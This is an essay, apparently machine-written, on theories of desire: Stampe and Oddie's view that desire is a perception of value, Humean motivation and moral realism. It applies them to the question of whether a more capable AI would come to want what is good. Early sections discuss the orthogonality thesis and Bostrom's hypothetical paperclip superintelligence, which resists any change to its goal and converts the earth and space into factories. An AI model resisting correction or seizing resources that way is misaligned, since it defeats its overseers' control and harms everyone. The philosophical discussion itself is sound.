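# Desire as the perception of value, and whether a more capable AI would see what is good

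## Intelligence, goals and theories of desire

Philosophers have long disagreed about what desire is. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie independently developed an account on which desire resembles perception, so that to want a thing is for it to appear good. They have in mind a complex sort of perception, closer to seeing that a man looks like Mikhail Gorbachev than to seeing that a light looks white. Their account bears on a dispute about whether a machine could become far more intelligent than any human being and still pursue something worthless or terrible.

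### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, as Nick Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that, with few exceptions, an agent could in principle have any final goal at all, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, with every point standing for a possible agent. The axes are orthogonal, or at right angles, because an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

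The usual illustration is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal, and it would turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In 2012 Bostrom added a machine that counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that calculates the digits of pi forever. He thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human-like values.

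Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and much depends on this definition. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he never minds a pain due on a future Tuesday. The man therefore prefers agony on a Tuesday to a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning around his preference. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, thinks "efficiency" would be a better term for intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and "capability" is another common one.

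Someone who feels that a truly intelligent being would reject the goal of maximising paperclips has not yet contradicted Bostrom, and may only be using "intelligent" in a fuller sense. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which takes the orthogonality thesis as a premise, uses "intelligence" for optimising within a goal and "wisdom" for questioning whether the goal merits optimising at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, is impatient with the question of labels, since refusing to call a machine "intelligent" does not make it less powerful if it can build structures large enough to capture the output of a star.

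Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent that had it. Bostrom adds that a very simple mind might have no room for very complicated goals. None of these exceptions rules out a highly intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

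The thesis also has a weak and a strong form, which Yudkowsky separates with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip anyone makes. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out which policies yield the most paperclips, or remembering to grow food in the meantime. Since people could do this for money, Yudkowsky reasons, there could be an agent that does it for nothing because it wants paperclips. The weak form claims only that such an agent is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, since the only hard thinking it has to do is about how to get paperclips. An agent will fail if its goal is hopeless, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but the pointlessness of a goal doesn't make it harder to pursue.

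The strong form would be wrong if an agent could stay devoted to paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are, and if that failure made it a worse thinker than its rivals. The weak form could still be true, because a paperclip maker would still be possible, even if it were less capable.

Neither form of the thesis is a forecast. Bostrom's thesis leaves open how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, and Armstrong distinguishes the claim that such agents can exist from the claim that people could build them. He warns designers that high intelligence will not produce good goals on its own. He also points out that anyone who denies that such agents can exist must accept that there is some goal for which a whole society, highly motivated and given a million years, could not design an efficient machine.

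Claims about which goals an AI is likely to have are easier to dispute than claims about which goals are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic, arguing that evolved intelligence already contains values because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it does not show that a designed machine could not want paperclips, and what an organism needs is not obviously the same as what is good. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further, arguing that if moral values are objective, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will align with them whether or not its designers want it to. This assumes that there are objective values to discover and that discovering them changes what one does. Philosophers have long disputed both assumptions.

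### Real value and what moves people

Value realism is the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone wants or believes. In *Moral realism*, Jonathan Dancy (2011) illustrates the moral version by saying that agreement cannot make an action right any more than it can make a bomb safe. On this view, people can be wrong about value even when they are careful, honest and unanimous. But independence from minds is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which depend on minds for their design but go on existing when nobody is thinking about them.

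Opponents of moral realism reject it for different reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), non-cognitivists deny that moral claims report facts. They think someone who calls slavery wrong is expressing an attitude towards it. Error theorists accept that moral claims purport to report facts but think that none succeeds, just as no claim about astrological forces does. Constructivists accept that there are moral truths but derive them from commitments people already have, for example by asking what fully rational agents or impartial spectators would endorse. Some philosophers count constructivism as a kind of realism, but it would be a poor basis for the hope in *Against Coercion*, because a machine without those human commitments might have nothing to discover.

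Realism alone implies nothing about motivation. The depth of the Pacific is a fact, but learning it moves nobody to do anything in particular. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, thought that objective values would have to be different. His model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes at length, was Plato's Form of the Good. Anyone who knew the Form would pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. Mackie concluded that nothing so strange exists. Most philosophers since, including realists, have instead dropped the requirement that objective values motivate everyone who knows them. A person can grasp that something is good and be too weak-willed to act on it, or have a temperament that prevents it from motivating them.

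Many of them do accept a more modest thesis, judgement internalism, which holds that sincerely judging that one ought to do something necessarily brings some motivation to do it. The motivation may be faint, other desires may outweigh it, and depression may extinguish it. Suppose a woman thinks she should keep a promise rather than stop to help a stranger, and is somewhat motivated to keep it. If she changes her mind about which matters more, her motivation ordinarily changes too. Michael Smith argues that a necessary connection between judgement and motivation best explains why such changes are reliable. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary and explain the changes by a further feature of the woman's character, such as a standing desire to do whatever is right.

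The two sides usually argue over the amoralist, a person who seems to make moral judgements competently but is not motivated by them. Externalists think such people are possible. Internalists answer that the amoralist does not really make the judgement and uses "wrong" only in inverted commas, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge what the judge wants to hear.

A paperclip maker that could pass any ethics exam would look much like an amoralist, and Bostrom seems to have allowed for one from the start. In 2003 he expected a superintelligence to surpass humans at ethics, to the extent that ethics depends on reasoning and weighing evidence, but he also insisted in the same paper that its designers would have to supply its motives. Judgement internalism does not rule out such a machine. As Yudkowsky observes, internalists usually make a claim about the person making the judgement,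 and a machine could predict exactly what people will call good without ever ranking anything as good itself. The orthogonality thesis conflicts only with a much stronger internalism, which holds that any being that understands what is right must be moved by it.

The background to all this is David Hume's argument, in the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* titled *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reason alone never moves anyone. Reasoning either compares ideas, as in arithmetic, or traces causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and otherwise he would not care about the sum. Likewise, knowing that one thing causes another doesn't interest a person who cares about neither. Hume therefore calls reason "the slave of the passions", because it only directs an impulse that must come from somewhere else.

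Hume has another, less often quoted argument about the nature of desire. He thinks a belief is a sort of copy of how things are, so it can fail to match the original, but a passion is not a copy of anything. Being angry is in this respect like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall, and it makes no sense to call such a condition false. This is why he can write that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of his finger. For Hume, desires go wrong only indirectly, when they rest on a mistaken belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious will stop longing for it once he learns that it is not.

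The modern Humean theory of motivation keeps the central claim that belief never moves a person without some desire. It is probably still the majority view. Its defenders often appeal to direction of fit. A belief that conflicts with the facts should be revised, whereas a desire that conflicts with them is merely unsatisfied and may reasonably persist until the world changes. Opponents such as Thomas Nagel and John McDowell hold that believing an act is right can move a person by itself. They point to people who resist a strong temptation and later explain that they believed resisting was right, without mentioning a desire. Humeans reasonably reply that people don't reliably know their own motives.

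These positions are hard to hold all at once. If moral judgements are beliefs, as realists think, and beliefs alone never motivate, it is hard to see how moral judgements could necessarily motivate. Non-cognitivists take this as evidence that moral judgements are not beliefs. Some realists answer with the case of pain. Someone who says that something is about to hurt but has no inclination to avoid it seems either insincere or confused, yet few people doubt that a claim about pain reports a fact. So perhaps some factual judgements do necessarily motivate.

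Bostrom notes that the Humean theory would support the orthogonality thesis by ruling out one way intelligence could lead to good motives, namely through true beliefs about what is good. He argues, however, that the thesis can hold without the theory.

### What a desire is

According to the Humean theory, desire moves people to act, but the theory leaves open what a desire is. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who wants a cup of tea. She will tend to make herself one. If she has to wait, she will feel the urge, find the thought of tea pleasant and keep returning to it, and tea will seem to her like a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these is the desire itself and which only tend to accompany it.

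According to motivational theories, a desire is a tendency to act. Nora wants tea because she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her some, such as filling the kettle or asking a friend. She may still do nothing if she is asleep or wants something else more. Lauria and Deonna (2017) say in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* that most philosophers since Hume have assumed a view of this kind and few have defended it in detail. The view is attractive because it explains why desires lead to action, and it fits a dog as easily as it fits Nora. But it may also count some tendencies as desires when they are not. Stampe describes a tennis player who does not want to double fault, but who believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way.

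Evaluative theories go back at least to Aristotle. According to these theories, Nora's desire for tea consists in tea appearing good to her, and this desire gives her the tendency to fill the kettle. "Good" is meant broadly. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, David Pineda-Oliva (2021) rejects the evaluative view but warns against reading it as a claim about moral goodness, since people also want to do things like play with their hair. In one old version, perhaps Socrates's, to want tea is simply to believe that tea is good. Stampe and Oddie instead treat the desire as an appearance, which can persist even when it conflicts with belief. Tea may still seem good to Nora after her doctor has convinced her that she would be better off without it.

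Whether a desire can be mistaken depends on which of these families of theory is right. On a motivational theory, Nora's desire will go unsatisfied if the tin is empty, but it does not misrepresent anything, which is what Hume thought about passions in general. On an evaluative theory such as Stampe's or Oddie's, her desire presents the tea as good, and it may not be. We can then ask how reliable desire is and whether it could improve, as we can with eyesight. Evaluative theories do not guarantee that anything has value, and if the error theorists are right that nothing does, every such appearance is an illusion.

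The two kinds of theory also describe the paperclip maker differently. On a motivational theory, for a machine to want paperclips is just for it to reliably steer the world towards them. On an evaluative theory, it wants them only if they appear good to it, and if value is real, that appearance could be wrong however well the machine plans. If desire is the perception of value, and value is real, would a more capable mind perceive it better and so come to want what is good?

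## To want something is for it to seem good

In *The Authority of Desire* (1987), Stampe holds that "desire is a kind of perception". When Nora wants tea, having some seems good to her, in the way that things seem when we look or listen. Stampe distinguishes this from believing, or judging, that something is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he points out that a person can consistently say she believes a cold swim is good although it doesn't seem good to her. But he thinks she can't consistently say that she wants the swim although it doesn't seem good to her.

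The "authority" in Stampe's title is the authority of a desire as a reason to act. On the usual account, a person has a reason to do something if she wants an outcome and believes that doing it will bring the outcome about. Nora has a reason to fill the kettle because she wants tea, and she doesn't first have to conclude that tea is good. Her desire seems to give her a reason by itself. Stampe asks what desires would have to be like for this to be true. If wanting tea were only a tendency to fill kettles, it would be hard to explain why it gave her a reason to fill one. Perception has this sort of authority. Seeing rain gives her a reason to believe that it is raining, without further argument. If wanting tea is like seeing that tea would be good, it could give her a reason to get some in much the same way.

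### Radioman and Radiowoman

Oddie develops Stampe's argument in his chapter of Deonna and Lauria's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017), using Warren Quinn's example of Radioman. In Oddie's version, a malevolent demon plants a chip in Radioman's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. He doesn't like the noise or enjoy turning the dial, and he would be just as happy if radios didn't exist. He has tried to stop and can't, much as a person with social anxiety can't stop blushing when she thinks everyone is looking at her.

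If a desire is just a disposition to act, then Radioman, who is disposed to turn on radios, wants them on. He says he doesn't, and Oddie believes him. Oddie also thinks the disposition gives Radioman no reason, not even a weak one, to turn on radios.

Radiowoman behaves exactly the same way, but the idea of a radio being on attracts her. It seems good to her, and she feels satisfied when the sound comes on. Oddie concludes that she does want the radios on, and that it makes sense for her to reach for the dial, given how things seem to her.

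He then supposes that the demon gave Radiowoman her desire too. If she found out, she would know that her desires about radios are no evidence of what is good. Oddie calls them systematic illusions of goodness and compares them to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who knows about the illusion has no reason to believe that the lines differ. Even if Radiowoman never finds out, her desire is defective, assuming that it isn't good for the radios to be on. Oddie therefore qualifies Stampe's claim about authority. A desire can give a good reason, but it may lose that power if it is inaccurate.

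So a desire that someone else installed can be a real desire and still be mistaken. But the contrast with Radioman doesn't prove that desires are appearances of value. Radiowoman also enjoys hearing the radio come on, and a philosopher who thinks desire is a disposition to take pleasure in things could explain the difference between her and Radioman just as well.

### Oddie's case for value appearances

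Oddie calls his view the value appearance thesis. To desire something is for it to appear good in some way, to be averse to it is for it to appear bad, and to be indifferent to it is for it to appear neither. The things that appear good are states, such as being in Kyoto or the war being over. Someone who says she longs for Kyoto longs to be there. Oddie is a realist about value, but the thesis doesn't depend on realism.

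One of his arguments is that people need some sort of data to learn that pleasure is better than pain. Purely formal principles about value can't show this, because they are consistent with nothing being better than anything else. An example is the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. In other areas, the data are appearances. A rose's looking pink is evidence that it is pink, though further evidence can outweigh it. Likewise, a thing's seeming good would be some evidence that it is good.

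Oddie argues that these data can't be beliefs, because beliefs would need support from other beliefs, and so on. Perceptual experience can end the regress because it doesn't require belief. A man who knows he is wearing rose-tinted glasses can see a rose as pink while believing it is white. Desire is independent of belief in the same way. A drunk man can want another drink while suspecting that it only seems a good idea because he is drunk. A person can also believe a film is good because a reliable critic recommends it, yet have no desire to see it.

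Avery Archer, in *Do Desires Provide Reasons?*, rejects part of Stampe's theory but gives another reason to compare desires with perceptions rather than beliefs. Suppose he has resolved to eat less cake and a colleague offers him a slice. He wants the cake and also wants to refuse it, which is not irrational. Similarly, a stick half under water can look bent and feel straight, but it would be irrational to believe both that it is bent and that it is straight.

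Oddie admits that the argument from evidence isn't decisive. Some emotions also present things as good or bad without requiring belief, so they could supply the data instead.

Another argument starts from the pull that good things seem to have. Oddie's book *Value, Reality and Desire* (2005) contains a version that he later found defective. He reasoned that when he wants something, it appears to him as needing to be pursued. The good just is what needs to be pursued, so what he wants appears to him as good. But a thing can appear to fit one description without appearing to fit another, even if both describe the same thing. The brightest body in the morning sky is also the brightest body in the evening sky, but the morning star can appear to be the first without appearing to be the second. Oddie could avoid this problem by defining the good as what needs to be pursued. But "needs to be pursued"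 means something like "ought to be pursued", and he has separate grounds for doubting that goodness can be defined by what we ought to do.

According to Chappell's (2007) review of *Value, Reality and Desire*, Oddie discusses why "It's good, but I have no desire for it" sounds strange when "It's good, but he has no desire for it" is an ordinary remark. Judgement internalism would explain the difference, because only the first speaker claims to be unmoved by her own judgement. Oddie instead explains it by saying that people usually believe a thing is good because it has seemed good to them, and that for it to seem good is for them to want it. A speaker who has the belief without the desire is therefore unusual, but not incoherent. Chappell thinks there is less to explain than Oddie supposes. "The rose is red, but it doesn't seem red to me" is only slightly odd, and it isn't odd at all once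 we learn about the lighting. Someone who has taken a friend's word that a thing is good can also say, without sounding strange, that she doesn't want it.

In his later version of the argument, Oddie agrees with the non-cognitivists that a person can judge something good and be unmoved, and he thinks this happens often. But he argues that it would be deeply puzzling if people were directly acquainted with goodness and still systematically indifferent to it. It shouldn't be a matter of luck that people who are aware of what is good feel drawn to it, and it isn't if that awareness consists in desire. A machine that had only learned from books which things are good would have beliefs about value, but Oddie's argument does not imply that it would want any of those things.

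### The argument from fitting attitudes

The newest of Oddie's arguments is the most intricate. It begins with a link that many philosophers see between values and attitudes. The admirable is not simply whatever people admire, because people sometimes admire frauds. It is what it is fitting to admire. The general form is:

Something has value V exactly when attitude F(V) is a fitting response to it.

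F(V) is the attitude that corresponds to the value V, as admiration corresponds to the admirable and delight to the delightful. Oddie asks which attitude corresponds to plain goodness. He calls it "favouring" for now and tries to work out what it must be like.

He first considers whether an attitude is "fitting" if one ought to have it. Suppose a demon threatens the world with disaster unless you admire a contemptible man. You ought to admire him, but he is still contemptible, so admiring him isn't fitting. Defining a fitting attitude as one that it is good to have leads to the same problem. If the demon will spare the world the worst possible outcome only if you desire that outcome, it is good for you to desire it, but the outcome is no less terrible. Philosophers call this the problem of the wrong kind of reason, because the threat is a reason to have the attitude but has nothing to do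 with the merits of its object.

A. C. Ewing and, following him, Jonas Olson answered that there are two sorts of "ought". You morally ought to admire the demon, but the "ought" of fittingness does not apply to him. Oddie thinks it is simpler to say that a fitting attitude is an accurate one. To admire the demon is to represent him as admirable, which he isn't. On this reading, the fitting response to something good must represent it as good.

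Next, Oddie asks whether favouring a thing requires it to be real, or at least requires believing that it is. Knowing something requires it to be true, whereas delighting in it only requires believing that it's true. An athlete who mishears the announcement can delight in having won the gold medal, but he can't go on delighting in it after he learns that he lost.

To show that favouring requires neither, Oddie borrows an argument from Krister Bykvist about goods that nobody exists to respond to. Let E be the state in which happy egrets exist, and let F be the state in which nobody ever exists who can favour anything. E and F together must have some value, whether good, bad or neutral. By the general form above, some degree of favouring or disfavouring must then fit the combination, so it must be possible for someone to favour it coherently. Suppose that favouring a thing requires it to be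 real:

1. Someone favours E and F together.
2. Then E and F are both real.
3. If F is real, nobody favours anything, which contradicts the first step.

If favouring a thing requires only believing that it is real, anyone who favours the combination must believe that nobody favours anything, herself included. That is incoherent, though not an outright contradiction. So the fitting response to goodness must be possible towards things that are not real and that nobody thinks are real.

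These two results alone don't establish Oddie's conclusion that the fitting response is an appearance of value, because value beliefs fit them too. A value belief also represents its object as good, and a person can believe that world peace would be good without believing that there is world peace. To rule out beliefs, Oddie needs the earlier arguments that the data of value can't be beliefs and that awareness of goodness should bring desire with it. He relies on all four points together and presents the value appearance thesis as the simplest explanation of them. He says that any other attitude that always brought desire with it would have to be more complicated than desire and probably rarer.

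The argument also needs there to be an attitude that goes with goodness in the way the general form requires. Bykvist doesn't think there is one, and he devised his example to rule out the candidates. Someone who agrees with him will find the arguments from evidence and from the pull of the good more persuasive than this one.

### How a cat can want its dinner

Rats want to get away from cats, but they seem unlikely to have any concept of goodness. Timothy Schroeder considers this a problem for any theory on which desire presents things as good. David Velleman makes a similar point about young children, who want things long before they have the concept of being worth wanting.

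Oddie answers with the example of his cat, Cloudy. When Cloudy's bowl is empty, it looks empty to him, and he meows until Oddie fills it. If Cloudy has no concepts, then the bowl can look empty to him even though he lacks the concept of emptiness. There is no obvious reason why a thing couldn't likewise seem good to a creature that lacks the concept of goodness.

Oddie offers two possible explanations of how this works. One is that experience can have content that goes beyond a creature's concepts. People see many more shades of colour than they have concepts for, and they presumably get their concepts of colour from seeing colours. Perhaps they get the concept of goodness from wanting things in the same way, whereas Cloudy wants things without ever forming the concept.

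The other possibility is that desire differs from perception in how it presents something, not in what it presents, much as a ball's roundness can be seen or felt. Perception presents the bowl as actually being full, while desire presents its being full as good. Cloudy can want the bowl to be full without thinking that the full bowl has a property called goodness, just as he can see it without thinking that it has a property called existence. Franz Brentano had a similar idea in the nineteenth century, and Daniel Friedrich and Federico Lauria have developed related ones.

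On this second account a desire can still be mistaken, even though goodness is no longer part of its content. A perception that presents a full bowl as the case is wrong if the bowl is empty, and a desire that presents a state as good would be wrong in the same way if the state were not good. Friedrich himself, though, describes the experience of desire as one of felt need and says that, strictly speaking, it does not represent its object as good. It is less clear what would make such an experience accurate or inaccurate.

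Archer suggests another reply for philosophers who use the theory to explain how desires give reasons. Since nobody expects babies to justify themselves, these philosophers could restrict the theory to creatures that can be criticised for their reasons and say that babies and cats have desires of some other kind. Jennifer Hawkins instead thinks that babies and animals may have rudimentary versions of the concepts.

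### Wanting what is evil

Ordinary temptation is no problem for Oddie, since Nora's tea can still seem good to her after the doctor's warning. Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* is a harder case. He says "Evil, be thou my good", and he seems to want things because they are bad.

According to Chappell, Oddie replies that Satan may want things he believes are evil, but that wanting a thing while experiencing it as evil would come close to a contradiction. If Satan is drawn both to evil and to its opposite, he is in conflict with himself, as a person can be. Chappell finds this an awkward description of malice, and suggests that Oddie weaken his claim slightly and say that desiring something is typically, but not always, experiencing it as good.

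Oddie attributes Satan's line to Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*. Chappell corrects the mistake and thinks Iago is a different kind of counterexample. Iago sees that Othello is good and hates him for it. He says of another character, Cassio, "He hath a daily beauty in his life / That makes me ugly", a line Chappell applies to Othello. So it seems a person can experience something as good without desiring it.

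The thesis in Oddie's 2017 chapter can allow for Iago. Oddie claims that all desires are appearances of value, but not that all appearances of value are desires. The fitting response to a good person might be love or admiration, and it would be strange to speak of desiring him in the relevant sense. Iago wants Othello's ruin, and that may well seem good to him, since he can't bear the comparison.

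The case of Satan matters more to whether seeing value better would make a mind want what is good. If Chappell's weaker claim is correct and some creatures want what they experience as evil, a mind could perceive value perfectly and still pursue the worst things it found. On Oddie's version this can't happen, because to perceive something only as evil is to be averse to it.

### Desires that end when satisfied

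People generally stop wanting things when they get them. Oddie imagines Hillary Clinton winning the 2016 presidential election. Until her opponent concedes, she wants to become the first female president. Afterwards she doesn't, or at least it would be odd for her to say she still does. Yet becoming president still seems good to her. Lauria, who calls this the death of desire, infers that wanting something is different from its seeming good.

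The case shows only that something can seem good to someone who doesn't desire it, and Oddie allows for that. But he would still need to explain why the desire ends when the thing continues to seem good.

In his explanation, Oddie distinguishes a broad sense of "desire" from a narrower one. To desire something in the broad sense is to prefer it to its absence, that is, for it to appear better than its absence. This sort of desire can survive any change in what a person believes about the facts. In his example, Héloise is at first unsure whether God exists and hopes that he does. A proof convinces her, and she feels deeply satisfied. Then she reads an argument from the existence of evil, decides that the proof was a sham, and feels frustrated. She prefers throughout that God exist, and her hope, satisfaction and frustration are that same preference combined with different beliefs.

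In the narrower sense, which Oddie calls prospective desire, a person wants something only while she is uncertain whether it is or will be the case. This kind of desire leads to action, and by definition it ends once she is sure. Clinton's prospective desire to be president ends on election night, but she still prefers being president to not being president.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who also have a chapter in Deonna and Lauria's collection, would not call the broad preference a desire. They think people cannot desire what they believe is already the case, or what they believe nothing they do could help bring about. Someone may think it would have been good if Mozart had lived to his late seventies, but on their view she can only wish that he had. So far this is mostly a disagreement about the word "desire". Prospective desires, the ones that make people act, can be appearances of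 value whether or not we also call wishes and contentment desires.

### Desires that nobody is feeling

Döring and Eker's main objection, which is harder to settle by choosing words, is that Stampe and Oddie have described only occurrent desires, such as the sudden longing to see one's nieces on passing two children in the street. Most people also want to live a long and healthy life, and they still want this in a dreamless sleep, when nothing seems good to them. Döring and Eker call this a standing desire. Leaving out such desires would be a serious limitation, because people mostly act on them without any conscious longing beforehand.

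Döring and Eker reject the obvious reply that a standing desire is a disposition for the thing to seem good when one thinks about it. Suppose Thomas plans to go to the kitchen for coffee, but for a while he is busy reading and doesn't think about it. He still wants to go while he reads, but during that time going never actually seems good to him. The theory, as they define it, requires anyone who desires something to be evaluating it positively at that moment.

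But Stampe and Oddie could give up that requirement without losing much. As Friedrich observes, a person can be afraid of death while asleep, and this doesn't show that fear has no characteristic feeling. He argues that desires a person isn't feeling can make sense of her actions because they are connected in the right way to experiences she has at other times. The theory would then define occurrent desires as value appearances and standing desires as dispositions to have such appearances.

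Döring and Eker also give examples in which what someone wants seems to differ from what seems good to her. Pauline loves films and wants to see a new one that has divided the critics. It might be a masterpiece or a fiasco, and if it is a fiasco she will regret having gone. Döring and Eker say that seeing it therefore doesn't seem good to her, even though she wants to. But Oddie requires only that it appear good in some way, and a chance of seeing a masterpiece might be enough. In another example, the incurable optimist Pollyanna goes to prison for a theft she didn't commit. She manages to see her sentence in a good light by thinking of all the time she will have for reading, but she doesn't want to go to jail. Her case, like Iago's, shows at most that some value appearances are not desires.

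Their treatment of Radioman is more troubling for the theory. They ask what we gain by supposing that turning on radios seems good to him. He still isn't doing it for the music or the news, so we now have to understand why having radios on would seem good in itself, which is at least as bizarre as his original behavior. They conclude that he seems strange because his goal is absurd, not because he doesn't see it as good.

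They also offer another way to distinguish a desire from a compulsion. A person who wants something tends to form intentions about it, fit it into her longer plans and adopt general policies for getting it, whereas she works around a compulsion as she would a bad knee. Radioman has a compulsion if he only finds himself turning the dial, but if he draws up a schedule for visiting all the radios in town, he has a desire, whether or not any of it seems good to him. By this standard, a machine that made long-term plans for producing paperclips could want paperclips without anything seeming good to it.

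This is a plausible alternative to Oddie's account of the two cases, so Radioman can't be decisive evidence for the value appearance thesis. But it doesn't affect the argument from evidence. Döring and Eker even allow that a thing's seeming good might justify the belief that it is good. They deny only that an appearance the person may not endorse can justify an action directly.

### Desires and coin flips

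Archer accepts for the sake of argument that desires represent things as good, but argues that they still don't give reasons in the way perceptions do. He may reasonably believe that it is raining if he looks out of the window and sees rain, but not if he is in a room with no windows and picks "raining" by reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". The rhyme can give the right answer, but it provides no evidence for it.

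Archer thinks that a random choice can take the place of a desire. Suppose he is sitting under a tree and a small branch is about to fall within reach. There is no reason for or against catching it. If he wants to catch it, deciding to do so is perfectly rational. If he has no desire either way and decides to catch it because of a coin flip, that decision is just as rational. Since the coin flip settles the decision equally well without giving him a reason, Archer concludes that the desire gave him no reason either.

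One might object that Archer would hardly bother to flip a coin unless he already wanted to do one thing or the other, and that this background desire is the real justification. Archer replies that if a desire for one of two things plus a coin flip can justify choosing a particular one, desires don't support intentions in the way that perceptions support beliefs. Suppose he can tell through a thin curtain that rain, snow or freezing rain is falling, but not which. He can't make it reasonable to believe that it is snowing by reciting a rhyme. He suggests that the background desire explains only why he is motivated to act at all.

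The difference that the comparison reveals may be one between beliefs and intentions. We need evidence before we believe something, but we don't always need a reason before we do something harmless. A better test would be an action that involves effort or discomfort, which Archer's examples leave out. If he had to get up and walk across a muddy field to catch the branch, wanting to catch it would at least begin to explain why the walk was worth it, and a coin flip wouldn't. Even if he is right, his conclusion counts against Stampe's account of authority, not against the claim that desires are appearances of value, which he says his argument leaves open.

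### Desire as belief

Alex Gregory agrees with Stampe and Oddie that desires present their objects favourably, but he thinks they do this because they are beliefs. McCormack (2023) sets out Gregory's view and replies to it in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*. Gregory holds that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it, where the belief comes with a disposition to act. On this view, Radioman's behaviour makes no sense because he doesn't believe he has a reason to turn on radios.

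Gregory's main argument is that desires respond to evidence. Suppose I want a cup of coffee, then remember that it would be my third before noon and that a third would make me feel sick, so I no longer want it. A belief that I had a reason to drink coffee would change in the same way, but an appearance would not. The lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal even when I know they are equal. Gregory admits that beliefs can sometimes alter what people see, but he thinks this happens whether or not the beliefs support the appearance. Telling someone that there are snakes nearby might make vines look like snakes to her, but so might telling her that there are none.

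McCormack replies that Gregory makes desires out to be more reasonable than they are. We expect a person who learns that her belief is false to give it up almost at once, but we don't expect the same of her desires. She may still want the third coffee even when she is sure it will make her sick. Gregory can say that some beliefs are stubborn too, but this is the exception for beliefs and quite normal for desires.

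McCormack also explains why desires respond to evidence. A desire depends on how a person pictures its object, and evidence can change that picture and so change what seems good about the object. Nobody can want coffee for its taste without some idea of how coffee tastes. If I remember that I have just brushed my teeth, I picture the coffee mixed with mint, and it no longer seems good.

Learning a fact can reasonably change how things look to us. McCormack describes two women in a forest with only one species of eucalyptus, whose young trees have round leaves and whose mature trees have long ones. Giulia sees two kinds of tree, while Valentina, who knows the species, sees one. After Valentina explains, Giulia comes to see the small trees as young versions of the tall ones. Similarly, a vegan who wants marshmallows may find them repulsive as soon as she learns that they contain gelatine.

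On McCormack's account, evidence affects desire only through a person's capacity to pick out what is valuable in the things they picture, and that capacity can go wrong on its own. For example, it may be too sensitive to pleasure, or mistake one pattern of features for another that really is good. So a person may know all about the mint and still want the coffee.

David Lewis used decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, to raise a further difficulty for the view that desires are beliefs. He considered the claim that a rational person is motivated to bring something about exactly to the extent that she believes it is good. He showed that this claim leads to inconsistencies in the standard framework, because a rational person revises her beliefs and her desires in different ways when she learns something new. Several philosophers have tried to rescue the claim by reformulating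 it, and the question remains open. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis's result doesn't apply to Stampe's or Oddie's views, since neither thinks a desire is a belief.

Gregory's and McCormack's views have different implications for a mind that knows more than we do. If desires are beliefs about reasons, as Gregory holds, a mind that corrected all its beliefs about reasons would also correct its desires. If desires are appearances, as McCormack holds, better information would help such a mind understand the things it might want, but what seemed good to it would also depend on how well it could perceive their value.

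## When a value appearance is a perception of real value

In his chapter of Deonna and Lauria's collection, Oddie points out that realists, idealists and nihilists about value can all accept the value appearance thesis. A realist can add that a thing may seem better or worse than it is. An idealist can say that facts about what is good consist entirely of facts about what people desire. A nihilist can treat every desire as an illusion.

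Whether a mind could get better at wanting what is good depends on which of these views is true. If nihilism is true, it could not, because no desire is ever accurate. If idealism is true, wanting what is good may be too easy. If whatever a creature desires is good, at least for that creature, then the paperclip maker is already right about paperclips, and there would be no error for greater capability to correct.

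Oddie explains a subtler idealism about value by starting from George Berkeley's view that a tree exists only if someone experiences it. Later philosophers weakened this to the claim that a tree exists if a suitably placed observer would experience it. An idealist about value can likewise say that a thing is good if suitably placed creatures would respond to it favourably. What is good then depends on which creatures count. If only human responses count, the paperclip maker is mistaken, but only by a human standard. Under realism, the standard doesn't depend on what machines or people want, and a mind could come closer to it as it improved.

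### Values that cause desires

Oddie supplies the realism separately, in *Value, Reality and Desire*, and calls it robust. On this view, there are facts about value that have effects and do not reduce to facts about desires or any other non-value facts. "Values can affect us, causally," he writes in a passage that Chappell quotes, and he thinks we know about value only because of those effects. When a man sees a stranger's kindness and wants to be more like her, the goodness of what she did has acted on him and caused his desire.

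A value appearance is a perception only if it is accurate because it responds to the value. This causal condition matters because an appearance can also be accurate by luck. A man who hallucinates a clock showing ten past four does not see the time, even if it is ten past four. Similarly, if a demon gave a woman desires at random and one of them was for something good, that desire would be accurate, but she would not be perceiving value.

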